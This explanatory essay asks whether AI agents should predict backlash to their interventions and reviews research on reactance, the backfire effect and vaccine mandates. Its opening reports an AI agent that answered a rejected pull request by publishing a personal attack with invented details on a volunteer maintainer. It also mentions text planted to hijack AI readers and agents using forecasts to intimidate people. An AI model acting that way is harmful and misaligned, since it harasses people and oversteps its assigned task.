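# Should AI agents anticipate the backlash their own interventions provoke?

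## The question and what counts as backlash

People who try to change what others believe or do often meet resistance, which sometimes leaves matters worse than if they had done nothing. Campaigners, regulators and advertisers have long planned for this. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, now do similar work. They send messages, moderate forums, campaign and advise on policy. The question is whether such an agent should predict how people will react to its interventions and adjust its actions accordingly. An intervention here is any act by an agent that is meant to change, or foreseeably changes, what people in a social or political setting believe or do.

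### A rejected code change

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library that is downloaded about 130 million times a month and maintained by volunteers. Anyone may propose such a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer accepts or closes it. Willison (2026) noted that the issue the agent had picked up was labelled "Good first issue" and described a possible minor gain in speed. In *First Open Source Contribution*, a post on the agent's blog, Rathbun (2026) wrote that a script swapped one function for faster ones in 52 places across 20 files, and that matplotlib's automated checks failed almost immediately because the swap ignored differences in the shape of the data.

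Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed the request. The project required a human in the loop for any new code, someone who could show they understood the change, and the maintainers intended this issue for human contributors. Shambaugh called the closure routine in his own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent replied with a link to a new post on its blog, about 1,100 words long, that attacked him by name. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, attributed the closure to insecurity and a wish to protect "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the episode, including that some contributors will block AI submissions whatever their merit and that one should "fight back". The list included a prediction about how maintainers would act, but none about how people would react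 to an attack on one.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, apologized, and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder, he said he had not commissioned the post or read it before it went up. Shambaugh reprinted the statement on The Shamblog along with the agent's configuration. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work unattended on someone's computer. Its operator had told it to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, open pull requests and blog about the work. When it reported a maintainer's comment, he usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The file that set its personality contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". After the criticism started, he sent it one correction, "you should act more professional", and he left it running for six days after the attack.

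Some observers doubted the story. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* describes a mix of generated text and human intervention as likely. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. Part of his evidence was an activity log he published on The Shamblog, which showed that the attack came eight hours into a continuous 59-hour run. These are the estimates of one person, who was well informed but was also the target. Whether a human or the agent decided to publish, the problem of forecasting the backlash was the same.

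The reactions are fairly well documented, though nobody measured them. Critics gathered in the pull request, and the agent posted an apology. Pixel Envy reported that the agent deleted the attack, but Shambaugh, who was watching more closely, recorded that it stayed up after the apology. Shambaugh spent hours the same day drafting a rebuttal, which spread widely. The attack also won some people over. A headline in Ground News' *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes* put the share of commenters who believed the agent at a quarter, a rough figure at best. A reader of Shambaugh's blog reported that people had planted text in the agent's repository to hijack or block any AI model that read it. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*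 reported that the agent's profile said it would "cease all activity indefinitely" and that the operator deleted the machine it ran on.

### What the agent would have had to predict

An agent of this kind runs in a loop. A language model takes the goal and the current situation as input and picks an action, other software carries it out, and the result is fed back to the model for the next step. To choose well, the agent needs a way to estimate what each action would lead to, called its planning model. Many agents have no separate component for this, and the estimates come from the language model's training and any reasoning it writes before acting. The reaction model is the part of planning that predicts how affected people will respond to each action.

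When MJ Rathbun's script broke something, matplotlib's automated build exposed the fault before it affected any user. The agent had no comparable check on its conduct, including what it posted on its blog, so it found out how people would respond to the attack only by publishing it.

If the agent had paused first, it could have dropped the matter, asked Shambaugh what help the project would accept from an agent, argued politely for an exception, or attacked. A reaction model would have had to estimate, for each option, whether Shambaugh would reopen the request, whose side the other maintainers would take, whether outsiders would hear about it, and whether the operator would step in. It was easy to predict that maintainers who had kept an issue for human contributors would be very unlikely to give it to an agent that had just insulted the man who applied the rule. The size of the public reaction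 was much harder to predict, and Shambaugh saw little reason, when he reviewed the evidence, for anyone to have expected the post to go viral.

He was also an unusual target. He already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, he had removed his personal details from data brokers' files, and he had time to write a reply. "The next thousand people won't be ready", he wrote. A reaction model trained on ordinary targets might well have predicted that he would be intimidated, and an agent that cared only about getting its code accepted would then have had more reason to attack. An agent can forecast reactions accurately and still be inconsiderate, depending on how it uses the forecast.

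### Backlash and its look-alikes

Backlash is an adverse change in attitudes or behavior that an intervention causes, measured against what would have happened without it. Suppose an outcome, such as trust in a forum's moderators, is measured on a scale where higher is better. Let *Y*₁ be its value if the agent acts, and *Y*₀ its value for the same people over the same period if the agent does not. The intervention's effect on that outcome is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, and a negative effect is backlash.

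Whether a drop in support counts as backlash depends on the comparison with *Y*₀. Suppose support for a measure stands at 50%, an agent campaigns for it, and support drops to 46%. If support would have stayed at 50% without the campaign, the campaign caused a backlash of four points. If bad economic news would have pushed support down to 42%, the campaign raised it by four points, even though support still fell. Nobody can observe both values for the same people, so the better studies assign an intervention at random and use the untreated group to estimate *Y*₀.

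An intervention can provoke backlash on one outcome and still succeed overall. A moderation agent may reduce the number of insults on a forum but lose some of the members' trust. The final verdict depends on the net effect, which is the intended effect minus the losses from backlash and from spillover, meaning effects on behavior or people outside the intervention's aim. The matplotlib affair also had a spillover. The attack led the technology site Ars Technica to publish an article about it with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site then withdrew the article, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

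Backlash occurs at different scales. One person may resent pressure and want to do the opposite (reactance), opponents may organize (countermobilization), or whole groups may move further apart (polarization). All are easy to confuse with other things.

An intervention can fail without causing backlash. Suppose an agent reminds 10,000 residents of a public meeting and leaves 10,000 similar residents alone, and 2% of each group attend. The reminders were wasted effort, but they didn't lower attendance. In a small trial, lower attendance in the reminded group would be only weak evidence of backlash, because a message with no effect will show a negative difference about half the time by chance.

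Opposition may also have existed before the intervention that makes it visible. Suppose an agent opens a web page for comments on a planned road closure, and 300 people object. They have disliked the plan for years but had nowhere to say so, and the page did not change their attitudes. If the page also brings them together and they form a campaign that would not otherwise exist, it has changed their behavior, and the campaign is backlash.

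Measuring resistance to AI-written code requires the same care. Matplotlib already required a human in the loop before the attack on Shambaugh. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that fifteen maintainers who discussed AI tools for more than two hours at the EuroPython conference in 2026 kept returning to the loss of human connection. A grievance that general has many causes besides one agent's blog post. Only the increase in hostility to AI contributors that the attack caused counts as backlash against MJ Rathbun, and including all later hostility would badly overstate it. The criticism in the thread and Shambaugh's rebuttal count, because it is hard to see how either would have happened without the attack. The closure of the pull request does not, since it came before the attack.

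The third look-alike is opinion that moves back once a demand has been met, a pattern political scientists call thermostatic.

Support for expanding a policy can fall because the policy has satisfied people, without any backlash. Suppose 60% of residents in a city with few bus lanes want more. The city builds some, and a year later only 40% want more, compared with 60% in a similar city that built none. Residents may want the same total number of lanes as before, and some are now satisfied because the city has reached it. To distinguish this from backlash, researchers need to ask residents how many lanes they want in total, not only whether they want more or fewer than now.

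### The case for foresight

The idea that actors should consider how others will react is much older than AI. In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why purposive action so often has consequences that nobody anticipated. Among the causes he named were ignorance, error and people's absorption in the immediate result they want. He added that a public prediction changes the situation and can thereby keep itself from coming true. At about the same time, the political scientist Carl Friedrich formulated a "rule of anticipated reactions", under which people subject to another's influence adjust their conduct in advance to the response they expect. In his example, British Foreign Office officials seldom reversed a policy under public pressure, because they asked almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to each move.

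Applied to an AI agent, the idea splits into separate questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to another without contradiction.

One question is whether an agent should predict reactions to its interventions at all. Prediction takes computation, and good prediction also takes information about the people concerned, which they may not want an agent to have. But predicting a reaction doesn't commit the agent to any course of action, since it could forecast an angry response and just warn its operator.

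An agent that predicts backlash must still decide whether the prediction should change its choice. A newspaper editor may know that a true story will enrage readers and print it anyway. The agent can also respond to the prediction without abandoning the intervention. It can keep its aim and change the wording or timing, or it can ask the affected people first.

Which reactions should count? Shambaugh closed the request under a rule his project had adopted to protect itself. Someone else might stage outrage purely to make an agent back off. That would be a strategic threat, a reaction that people announce or stage to make the agent change course. An agent that gave every predicted reaction equal weight would give the most influence to whoever threatened the most trouble.

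The case for building foresight into agents rests on four premises:

1. Reactions to interventions are large enough to matter.
2. An agent can predict them better than the base rate alone would allow, the base rate being how often backlash follows interventions of a given kind.
3. Agents that use such predictions make better choices.
4. The gains exceed the harms that foresight itself brings, namely timidity, surrender to threats and manipulation.

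If all four hold, an agent should predict reactions and consider them in its decisions. The argument depends on all four. If reactions are rare and slight, an agent loses little by ignoring them. If they are large but case-by-case predictions are no better than past frequencies, a table of those frequencies is enough, and a reaction model only adds work. Even good predictions may not improve any choice, for instance when every available option would provoke the same people to the same degree.

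The premise about harms, by contrast, concerns how foresight affects the agent's own conduct. A timid agent drops useful work because somebody might complain. One that gives in to threats teaches people that threats work. A manipulative agent fails in the opposite way. It learns where resistance will come from and uses that knowledge to get around it, as MJ Rathbun might have done with a better estimate of what would frighten a maintainer. These harms can grow as predictions become more accurate, so better prediction alone does not settle whether the gains are worth having.

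The premises may also hold for some kinds of intervention but not others. For example, a reminder about a public meeting differs from a public attack on a named volunteer in how strongly people react, how much past experience there is to predict from, and what the agent gives up by holding back.

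## Reactance: how individuals resist pressure

The case for anticipating backlash assumes that reactions to interventions are large enough to matter. The smallest-scale reaction is reactance, one person's resentment of pressure. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1960s, many with health messages and some recent ones with chatbots.

### Brehm's theory

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four steps: people have a freedom, something threatens it, the threat arouses reactance, and they try to restore the freedom.

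Suppose a moderation agent on a gardening forum writes to a member, "You must stop posting links to your shop." She will feel reactance only if she believes she is free and able to post links. If the forum has never allowed links, she has no such freedom to lose. Brehm's theory covers freedom of opinion and feeling as well as action, so people can also feel reactance when someone tries to change their minds.

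A threat is anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise, such as the agent's message. A filter that deleted every link would instead eliminate the freedom. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) notes in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that any attempt at persuasion can count as a threat to some extent.

A threat to someone's freedom arouses reactance, a drive to get that freedom back. The drive is stronger when the freedom is important to the person, when the threat is severe and when the sender of a message is obviously trying to persuade. In a 2021 study by Rosenberg and Siegel, reactance to a controlling message was greatest among people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. People who had felt uncertain reacted to it much as they did to a supportive message.

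The forum member can then restore her freedom directly by posting more links than before, which researchers call a boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of college students who became too young to drink legally when the drinking age rose from 18 to 21, and who then drank more. She can also restore it indirectly. She might enjoy watching other members break the rule, insist that links do no harm, or attack whoever sent the message. If nothing works, she may give up and feel helpless.

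An agent can easily miss the indirect routes. If the member stops posting links but tells everyone that the moderators are petty tyrants, an agent that counts only links will record a success.

### Measuring anger and counter-arguing

For decades researchers had no direct measure of reactance, and Brehm himself doubted that one was possible. When a message failed or had the opposite effect, researchers often attributed this to reactance without independent evidence that anyone had felt it. Because any failure could be explained this way afterward, the explanation could not predict which messages would fail.

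In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested four accounts of what reactance consists of: only counter-arguing, only anger, both with separate effects, or an inseparable blend of the two. In one experiment on flossing and another on student drinking, they varied how strongly the messages threatened people's freedom and checked which account best explained the resulting attitudes. The blend fitted best in both experiments, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally. A later meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Rains, covering 4,942 people, supported this account.

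In the procedure Reynolds-Tylus describes, participants read a message and then rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it made them. They also write down what they were thinking as they read. Research assistants split this text into single thoughts, set aside feelings and off-topic thoughts, and count the negative thoughts that remain. Participants also answer separate questions about whether they felt their freedom was threatened, such as whether they agree that "The message tried to make a decision for me".

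Those separate questions are necessary because a message can annoy people for reasons unrelated to freedom, such as bad grammar or an ugly font. An agent that counts angry replies has the same problem, because it can't tell from the count whether people resent the pressure or the clumsy writing. It should leave them more choice in the first case and write better in the second.

### What forceful wording costs

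Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, pooled 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. They mainly compared messages that strongly threaten freedom, using phrases such as "you must", to milder ones that use words like "perhaps". The forceful messages raised reactance overall (*r* = .20), as well as anger (*r* = .21) and negative thoughts (*r* = .17) measured separately. Both anger (*r* = −.23) and negative thoughts (*r* = −.18) correlated negatively with persuasion.

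Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation, so these are small to moderate. If equal numbers of people read each version and their reactance scores follow a bell curve, *r* = .20 means the two averages differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader of the forceful version would then show more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of the mild one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference. The link between anger and persuasion is similarly weak. About 43% of the angrier half of readers would be more persuaded than the median reader, compared with 57% of the calmer half.

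Multiplying the two links (.21 and −.23) gives a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion by provoking anger. The product is about −.05, which corresponds to a loss of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. If 50 in 100 people would follow the mild version of some advice, about 46 would follow the forceful one. An agent writing to one person could ignore that difference, but if it wrote to 100,000 people, about 4,000 fewer would follow the advice.

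This estimate assumes that anger causes people to reject the message. But people who never meant to take the advice may both resent it and ignore it, which probably explains some of the correlation. The estimate also leaves out any effect of wording that does not depend on anger. For example, forceful messages may be clearer. Reynolds-Tylus describes a standing dilemma for health campaigns, in which explicit advice is easier to understand but more threatening.

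*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The results broadly agreed with reactance theory, but the size of the effects varied significantly from study to study, and differed with the type of sample and with participants' age and gender. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) describes the link between reactance and lower persuasion as consistent but relatively weak. The researchers also counted the threatening features in each message, such as imperatives and exclamation marks, but the count did not predict how strongly people reacted. An agent that simply searched its drafts for words like "must" would therefore predict people's reactions poorly.

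Some changes of wording seem to reduce reactance more than others. People feel less threatened when a message offers two or more ways to comply, such as wearing protective clothing or applying sunscreen. Ending with a reminder that the choice is theirs has worked in some experiments, but a reminder of under ten words had no effect in a study of radio advertisements for organ donation. Stories also reduce reactance, partly because they make the attempt to persuade harder to notice, which raises the problem of covert persuasion. Whether a message stresses the gains from acting or the losses from not acting appears to matter very little, as Li and Shi found a correlation with reactance of −.02.

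An agent can use comparisons of this kind to choose between two messages, but not to judge whether sending either is better than sending nothing, because both groups received a message. A forceful message can be less persuasive than a mild one and still persuade more people than silence would. Extra reactance to "you must" is therefore a drawback of the wording, but not yet evidence of backlash.

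### When the messenger is an AI

People may object to a message because an AI agent sent it, whatever its wording. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) separated this objection from the dislike of persuasion. In February and March 2026, they recruited 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant named a political or social issue that mattered to them personally, then read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them about it. The campaign aimed either to inform or to persuade them, and its representative was either a human or an AI chatbot. This 2×2 design produced four versions, each read by about 450 people per country. Participants then rated the outreach on scales from 1 to 7.

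The table gives Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's estimated effects in scale points. The persuasion figures compare persuasive with informational outreach, averaged over human and AI messengers. The AI figures compare the chatbot with a human messenger, averaged over both kinds of outreach.

| Outcome | Persuasion, US | Persuasion, UK | AI, US | AI, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
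| Perceived threat to freedom | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Perceived positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Persuasive intent had its largest effect on people's feeling of threat, raising it by about half a standard deviation in both countries, as reactance theory predicts. Using a chatbot raised that feeling much less but reduced the acceptability of the outreach about as much as persuasive intent did. The researchers conclude that people object to AI outreach mainly because they think machines are the wrong kind of participant in political conversation. If so, softer wording will remove only part of the objection. Limiting the chatbot to information would not be enough either, since in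 the UK the negative effect of using AI was larger on several measures when the campaign only meant to inform.

Being contacted by AI did not significantly change people's willingness to take part in either country, and the confidence intervals make a drop of more than about a fifth of a scale point unlikely. Willingness was already low, averaging 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, perhaps because few people want to discuss an issue they care about with the other side. A campaign that tracked only how many people agreed to talk could therefore miss the damage to its reputation.

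Jungherr and Rauchfleisch predicted that the two penalties would amplify each other, so that persuasion by a chatbot would provoke more hostility than the two added together. They found no sign of this. None of the interactions was significant in the US, and in the four that were significant in the UK, each penalty was smaller when the other was present. People still viewed persuasion by AI most negatively overall, but an agent that predicted an extra penalty for the combination would overestimate the reaction.

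The participants judged a description of outreach and never talked to a campaigner or a chatbot. A real conversation may weaken or strengthen a stated intention to avoid future contact, depending on how pleasant it is. The setting was also close to a worst case for persuasion, since participants rated their issue above 6 out of 7 for importance and the campaign always disagreed with them. Every participant rated some form of outreach, so the figures do not show whether a chatbot campaign would do better or worse than contacting nobody.

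In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested a more realistic encounter. They asked 158 people in the US to imagine they were about to ignore good advice, for example by eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Each participant typed that intention to a GPT-4o chatbot in two different scenarios, and it replied in one of three styles. The direct chatbot told people what they should and should not do, and the polite one made suggestions. In the third style, which the researchers call verbal leakage, the chatbot seemed to let its disapproval slip out before correcting itself, as in "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV".

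Politeness reduced reactance. On scales from 1 to 7, average anger was 1.73 with the polite chatbot, 2.45 with the direct one and 2.39 with verbal leakage, and the sense of threat followed the same pattern. The polite chatbot was also the most persuasive. The researchers classified about 33% of written answers to it as expressing an intention to change plans, compared with 22% for verbal leakage and 11% for the direct style. One person wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that the advice was correct. Another, whom the direct chatbot had urged to vote, wrote that "it had no place in pushing me to vote or not".

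The trade-off in the paper's title is between low reactance and engagement. Participants found the polite chatbot less surprising than the others, and many called it bland or generic. One expected to forget its message. Some found verbal leakage funny and human, while others found it rude. But the styles did not differ significantly in how much people said the message had grabbed their attention or made them stop and think. The evidence for a trade-off therefore comes only from ratings of surprise and written comments, and the polite style did best on the outcome the advice was meant to change. Boredom might matter more over months of daily reminders, but each participant received only two pieces of advice, both about imaginary plans. Average anger was also low for every style, and well below the middle of the scale even for the direct chatbot.

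### Corrections and the backfire effect

Reactance is a state of anger and counter-arguing, and people can experience it without changing their beliefs. The backfire effect occurs when a correction leaves people believing a false claim more than they would have without the correction. Reactance could cause this effect, but so could a process that involves no anger. One proposed process is familiarity, in which a correction repeats the false claim and so makes it easier to recall and believe.

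The idea became famous through a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave people a mock news article with a real quotation from President George W. Bush implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when it was invaded in 2003. As *Nudges in a post-truth world* recounts, some versions added a correction from an official report, which had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction agreed more strongly that Iraq had the weapons than those who had not. An agent that took this result as typical would avoid correcting people on subjects tied to their politics.

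The result proved hard to repeat, even for Nyhan and Reifler. *Processing political misinformation* notes that in their next experiment, the correction moved conservatives in the intended direction and backfired only among those who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviewed the later attempts. In the largest, Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They picked issues likely to provoke a backfire but found none. Haglin repeated an earlier vaccine experiment by Nyhan and Reifler with identical methods and also found no backfire.

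Poor measurement may explain many reported backfire effects. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 81% of them came from studies that measured belief with a single question. People who are unsure about a claim may rate it 2 out of 10 one day and 4 three weeks later for no particular reason. If they read a correction in between, the rise looks like a backfire. The problem is worst among people who start with low ratings, because some of them scored low by chance and will tend to score higher the next time (regression to the mean). Noise can also mislead researchers who compare two groups at a single time, as Nyhan and Reifler did, especially if the effect appears only in a small subgroup.

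Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested this explanation directly. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. Only some received corrections after their first rating. In the first experiment, belief in a typical claim rose by two points or more in about 13% of the people who had read the correction and 24% of those who had not. Without the second group for comparison, the 13% could be mistaken for a backfire effect. The results of the second experiment also favored corrections, and in neither experiment was the rate of increase significantly higher among corrected people for any claim.

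The claims that seemed to backfire most were the ones people rated least consistently. Across the 21 claims, the correlation between consistency and apparent backfire was −.61 in the first experiment and −.73 in the second. How important people considered a claim did not predict backfire, although this had been a leading explanation. The participants were ordinary online volunteers, so the results provide little evidence about committed conspiracy theorists, but most studies that reported backfire used similar volunteers.

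Nyhan came to much the same view of his own finding in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), arguing that researchers and journalists had exaggerated how general the effect was. Corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, but the improvement often fades, or politicians and media outlets counteract it by repeating the false claim. An agent deciding whether to correct a factual error is therefore much safer predicting that the correction will have no lasting effect than that it will backfire. But this evidence is about belief in the claim, and a person can accept a correction while thinking less of whoever made it.

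### Annoyance and persuasion together

Research on climate messages shows that messages can both persuade people and provoke reactance. A consensus message tells people that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Chinn and Hart reported in 2021 that people who read such messages felt more reactance than people who read none, and that Republicans accounted for the difference. They warned that the messages might harden opposition to climate action. Other researchers disputed the strength of the evidence for reactance.

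*Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) pooled 20 US experiments with 19,200 participants in total. Each experiment compared people who received a consensus message with a control group that received no climate message, which makes it possible to detect backlash in a way that comparing two wordings does not. On average, the messages moved attitudes in the intended direction by 0.09 standard deviations, a very small gain. A randomly chosen reader of the message would hold a stronger climate attitude than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 52.5% of the time.

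The estimated effect was 0.11 for liberals and 0.06 for conservatives, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for conservatives ran from just below zero to 0.13, which is consistent with no effect but not with a substantial average backfire. Rode and colleagues describe the pattern as resistance. Some conservatives may well have reacted against the message, but on average the group did not move away from it.

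A message can have a positive average effect even if it moves some people the wrong way. Suppose it annoys 20 readers in 100 and shifts them by −0.20 standard deviations, but moves the other 80 by 0.16. The average effect is 0.2 × (−0.20) + 0.8 × 0.16, or about 0.09, the same as in the pooled experiments. These numbers are invented, and we can't tell from the real experiments how many people fell into each group. But they illustrate that to predict the net effect, an agent has to predict not only that the message will annoy some people, but also how many, how far it will move them, and how far it will move everyone else.

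With an average this small, the effect could also be negative in some settings. Rode and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study of conservatives could fall anywhere from −0.06 to 0.19. A campaign aimed mainly at conservatives could therefore do slight harm, so an agent running one would have good reason to test the message first on a small random sample, with a comparison group that receives nothing.

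## Spillover: what vaccine mandates show about predicted backlash

A rule threatens freedom more directly than a message does, because people who ignore it face a penalty. In 2021 many governments and employers told people to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or lose access to jobs, restaurants or travel. Some experts published predictions that these mandates would provoke a backlash, and researchers later measured how many people got vaccinated, making these some of the few backlash forecasts that have been tested this way.

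### What the experts predicted

Some experts expected mandates to put people off the COVID vaccine itself. *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (Albarracin, Jung and colleagues, 2021) quotes a review warning that mandates would probably meet resistance "even among originally receptive groups". In Route Fifty's *Forceful Vaccine Messages Backfire With Holdouts. How Can It Be Done Better?*, a communication scientist made a similar argument about people who had still held out in September 2021, the month President Joe Biden announced sweeping mandates.

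Others expected a spillover, in which people obey the rule but resist elsewhere. In 2020 the psychologists Philipp Sprengholz and Cornelia Betsch warned that people annoyed by a mandate might respond by "opting out of other vaccines that are still voluntary". For example, a nurse who needs the COVID vaccine to keep her job may get it and then refuse a voluntary flu shot.

Something like this may have happened in Western Australia. Half of the vaccine-hesitant people interviewed for *COVID Is Coming, and I'm Bloody Scared* got vaccinated because of the state's mandate, without changing their minds about the vaccine. Western Australia had the country's highest coverage for the third dose, which the mandate required of workers, but some of the lowest for the fourth, which was never required. The researchers caution that outbreaks also differed between states and that people's ideas about immunity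 were changing.

There were also reasons to predict the opposite. In the model from Schmelz and Bowles (2021), *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, enforcement can reduce people's willingness to comply, but willingness can also grow as they see others complying. We can't tell from theory alone which effect will be larger.

### What people said they would do

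*Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys and two experiments with 4,629 people in Germany and the United States. In the German surveys, support for compulsory COVID vaccination fell from 73% in April 2020 to 41% in October, before any vaccine was available. In June, the researchers randomly assigned the 993 people in that month's survey to imagine either a compulsory or a voluntary policy. Average reactance, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.44 under the compulsory policy and 2.54 under the voluntary one. Participants then rated how likely they were to get a flu shot.

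Each extra point of reactance was associated with a drop of 0.20 points in the intention to get a flu shot. The compulsory policy raised reactance by 0.94 points in the researchers' model, which implies a drop in intention of about 0.19 points. In the same model, the policy also had a positive effect of 0.20 points apart from reactance, though this was not statistically significant. The two effects nearly cancel out, so on average the mandate hardly changed flu-shot intentions.

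The average combines opposite effects. Among people who opposed mandates, the estimated loss through reactance was 0.85 points. Supporters showed a gain of 0.29 points, because they resented the voluntary policy more than the compulsory one. Telling people why high vaccination rates matter reduced the loss among opponents to 0.70 points.

Reactance may not have caused even the loss among opponents. The researchers assigned the policies at random but couldn't do the same with people's anger, and people who distrust vaccines may both resent a mandate and avoid flu shots.

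The second experiment, with 579 Americans, has a larger gap because it had no voluntary policy for comparison. Everyone imagined a mandate, which covered either all adults or only health workers. People who felt more reactance were less willing to get a flu shot, wear a mask or keep their distance, although reactance explained only 7% of the variation in mask wearing. These results can't show that a mandate lowered any of those intentions.

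Albarracin and colleagues studied people's willingness to get the required vaccine itself. In their main experiment, 606 US adults imagined that their employer either required vaccination against a new disease or left the decision to them. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average likelihood of getting the vaccine was 3.59 with the requirement and 3.36 without it. The researchers also measured proneness to reactance with statements such as "When someone forces me to do something, I feel like doing the opposite". The most reactance-prone people were less willing overall, but the requirement raised their average from 3.26 to 3.48, about as much as it raised the average for the whole sample.

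Requirements also did better in two smaller experiments, in which each participant considered every version of the employer's policy. In a survey of 299 people, 86% said they would get the COVID vaccine if they needed it for work, travel or school, while 68% said they would want it for free that day. That difference may exaggerate the effect of a requirement, since some people may have been willing to get vaccinated without one, but not that day.

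The two sets of results are compatible. Someone who refused a vaccine their employer required could lose their job, whereas skipping a flu shot carried no penalty in Sprengholz's experiments, so the same person could reasonably get the required vaccine and refuse the flu shot. The researchers also identified likely resisters differently. Albarracin measured how much people dislike being told what to do in general, and many who score high may have nothing against vaccines. Sprengholz measured opposition to the particular mandate, and that opposition is probably a better guide to who will resist it.

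In Albarracin's main experiment, reactance-prone people felt less moral obligation to get vaccinated when their employer required it (2.98 out of 5) than when the choice was theirs (3.29). This hints at a later spillover, because they might comply only while the rule lasts. The experiment did not follow them long enough to find out.

### What people did

People may refuse less often than they say they will. In the Austrian survey *Employer impact on COVID-19 vaccine uptake among nursing and social care employees*, 74% of 85 unvaccinated respondents said they would rather lose their job than get vaccinated once it became compulsory. The hesitant Western Australians who complied had decided that they would lose too much by refusing. An agent that took threats to refuse at face value would probably predict too many refusals.

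Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung, who was also one of Albarracin's co-authors, reviewed the evidence in *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* (*Perspectives on Psychological Science*, 2023). They found little sign that mandates, vaccine passports or payments reduced COVID vaccination in the population as a whole, though they thought mandates might backfire among people strongly opposed to them. They classed Sprengholz's German flu-shot experiment as showing no effect.

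The review's evidence on mandates was thin. Only one mandate study in its summary table measured actual vaccinations among health workers, while the others measured intentions. The review had more evidence on passports, which people had to show to enter places such as restaurants. One comparison of six countries found significant increases in vaccination in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland but not in Denmark or Germany. The search for studies ended in October 2022, too early to catch most delayed effects.

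A later paper, *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* (2024), estimates that US state mandates raised the share of vaccinated health workers by a modest 3 to 6 percentage points, from a starting level between 84% and 88%. The gain came in the first four weeks after the announcement.

City mandates seem to have achieved less. In *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes* (circulated in 2023, published in a journal in November 2025), Melo, Neilson and Kemboi studied nine cities, including New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, that required proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants and gyms. They compared each city with a combination of places without such a mandate, weighted so that its earlier trends resembled the city's. They found no significant effect on vaccinations, cases or deaths in any city. One reason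 they offer is that a city's rule is easier to avoid than a national one, because people can eat in the next town without crossing a border.

Vaccination did not fall significantly in the cities, so those results don't support predictions of backlash, though they also count against predictions of a large benefit. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* reports a result closer to backlash in Austria, where daily doses declined continuously after a mandate. But daily doses also fall once most willing people have had theirs. Overall, the evidence suggests that mandates raised uptake of the required vaccine or left it about the same, contrary to the more pessimistic forecasts.

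### The dispute over boosters and flu shots

The spillover prediction is harder to check because it concerns vaccines the mandates did not cover. In February 2024, communication researchers Stephen Rains and Adam Richards reported evidence for it.

Rains and Richards compared 19 US states that mandated COVID vaccination, typically for groups such as state employees, with 22 that banned such requirements. CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say* reports that COVID vaccination rates in the mandate states did not change significantly in the two months after the mandates began. But mandate states had lower booster uptake between November 2021 and May 2022, and fewer of their adults and children got flu shots that season. The booster gap was larger among states with lower COVID vaccination rates. Rains and Richards concluded that mandates could reduce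 voluntary vaccination.

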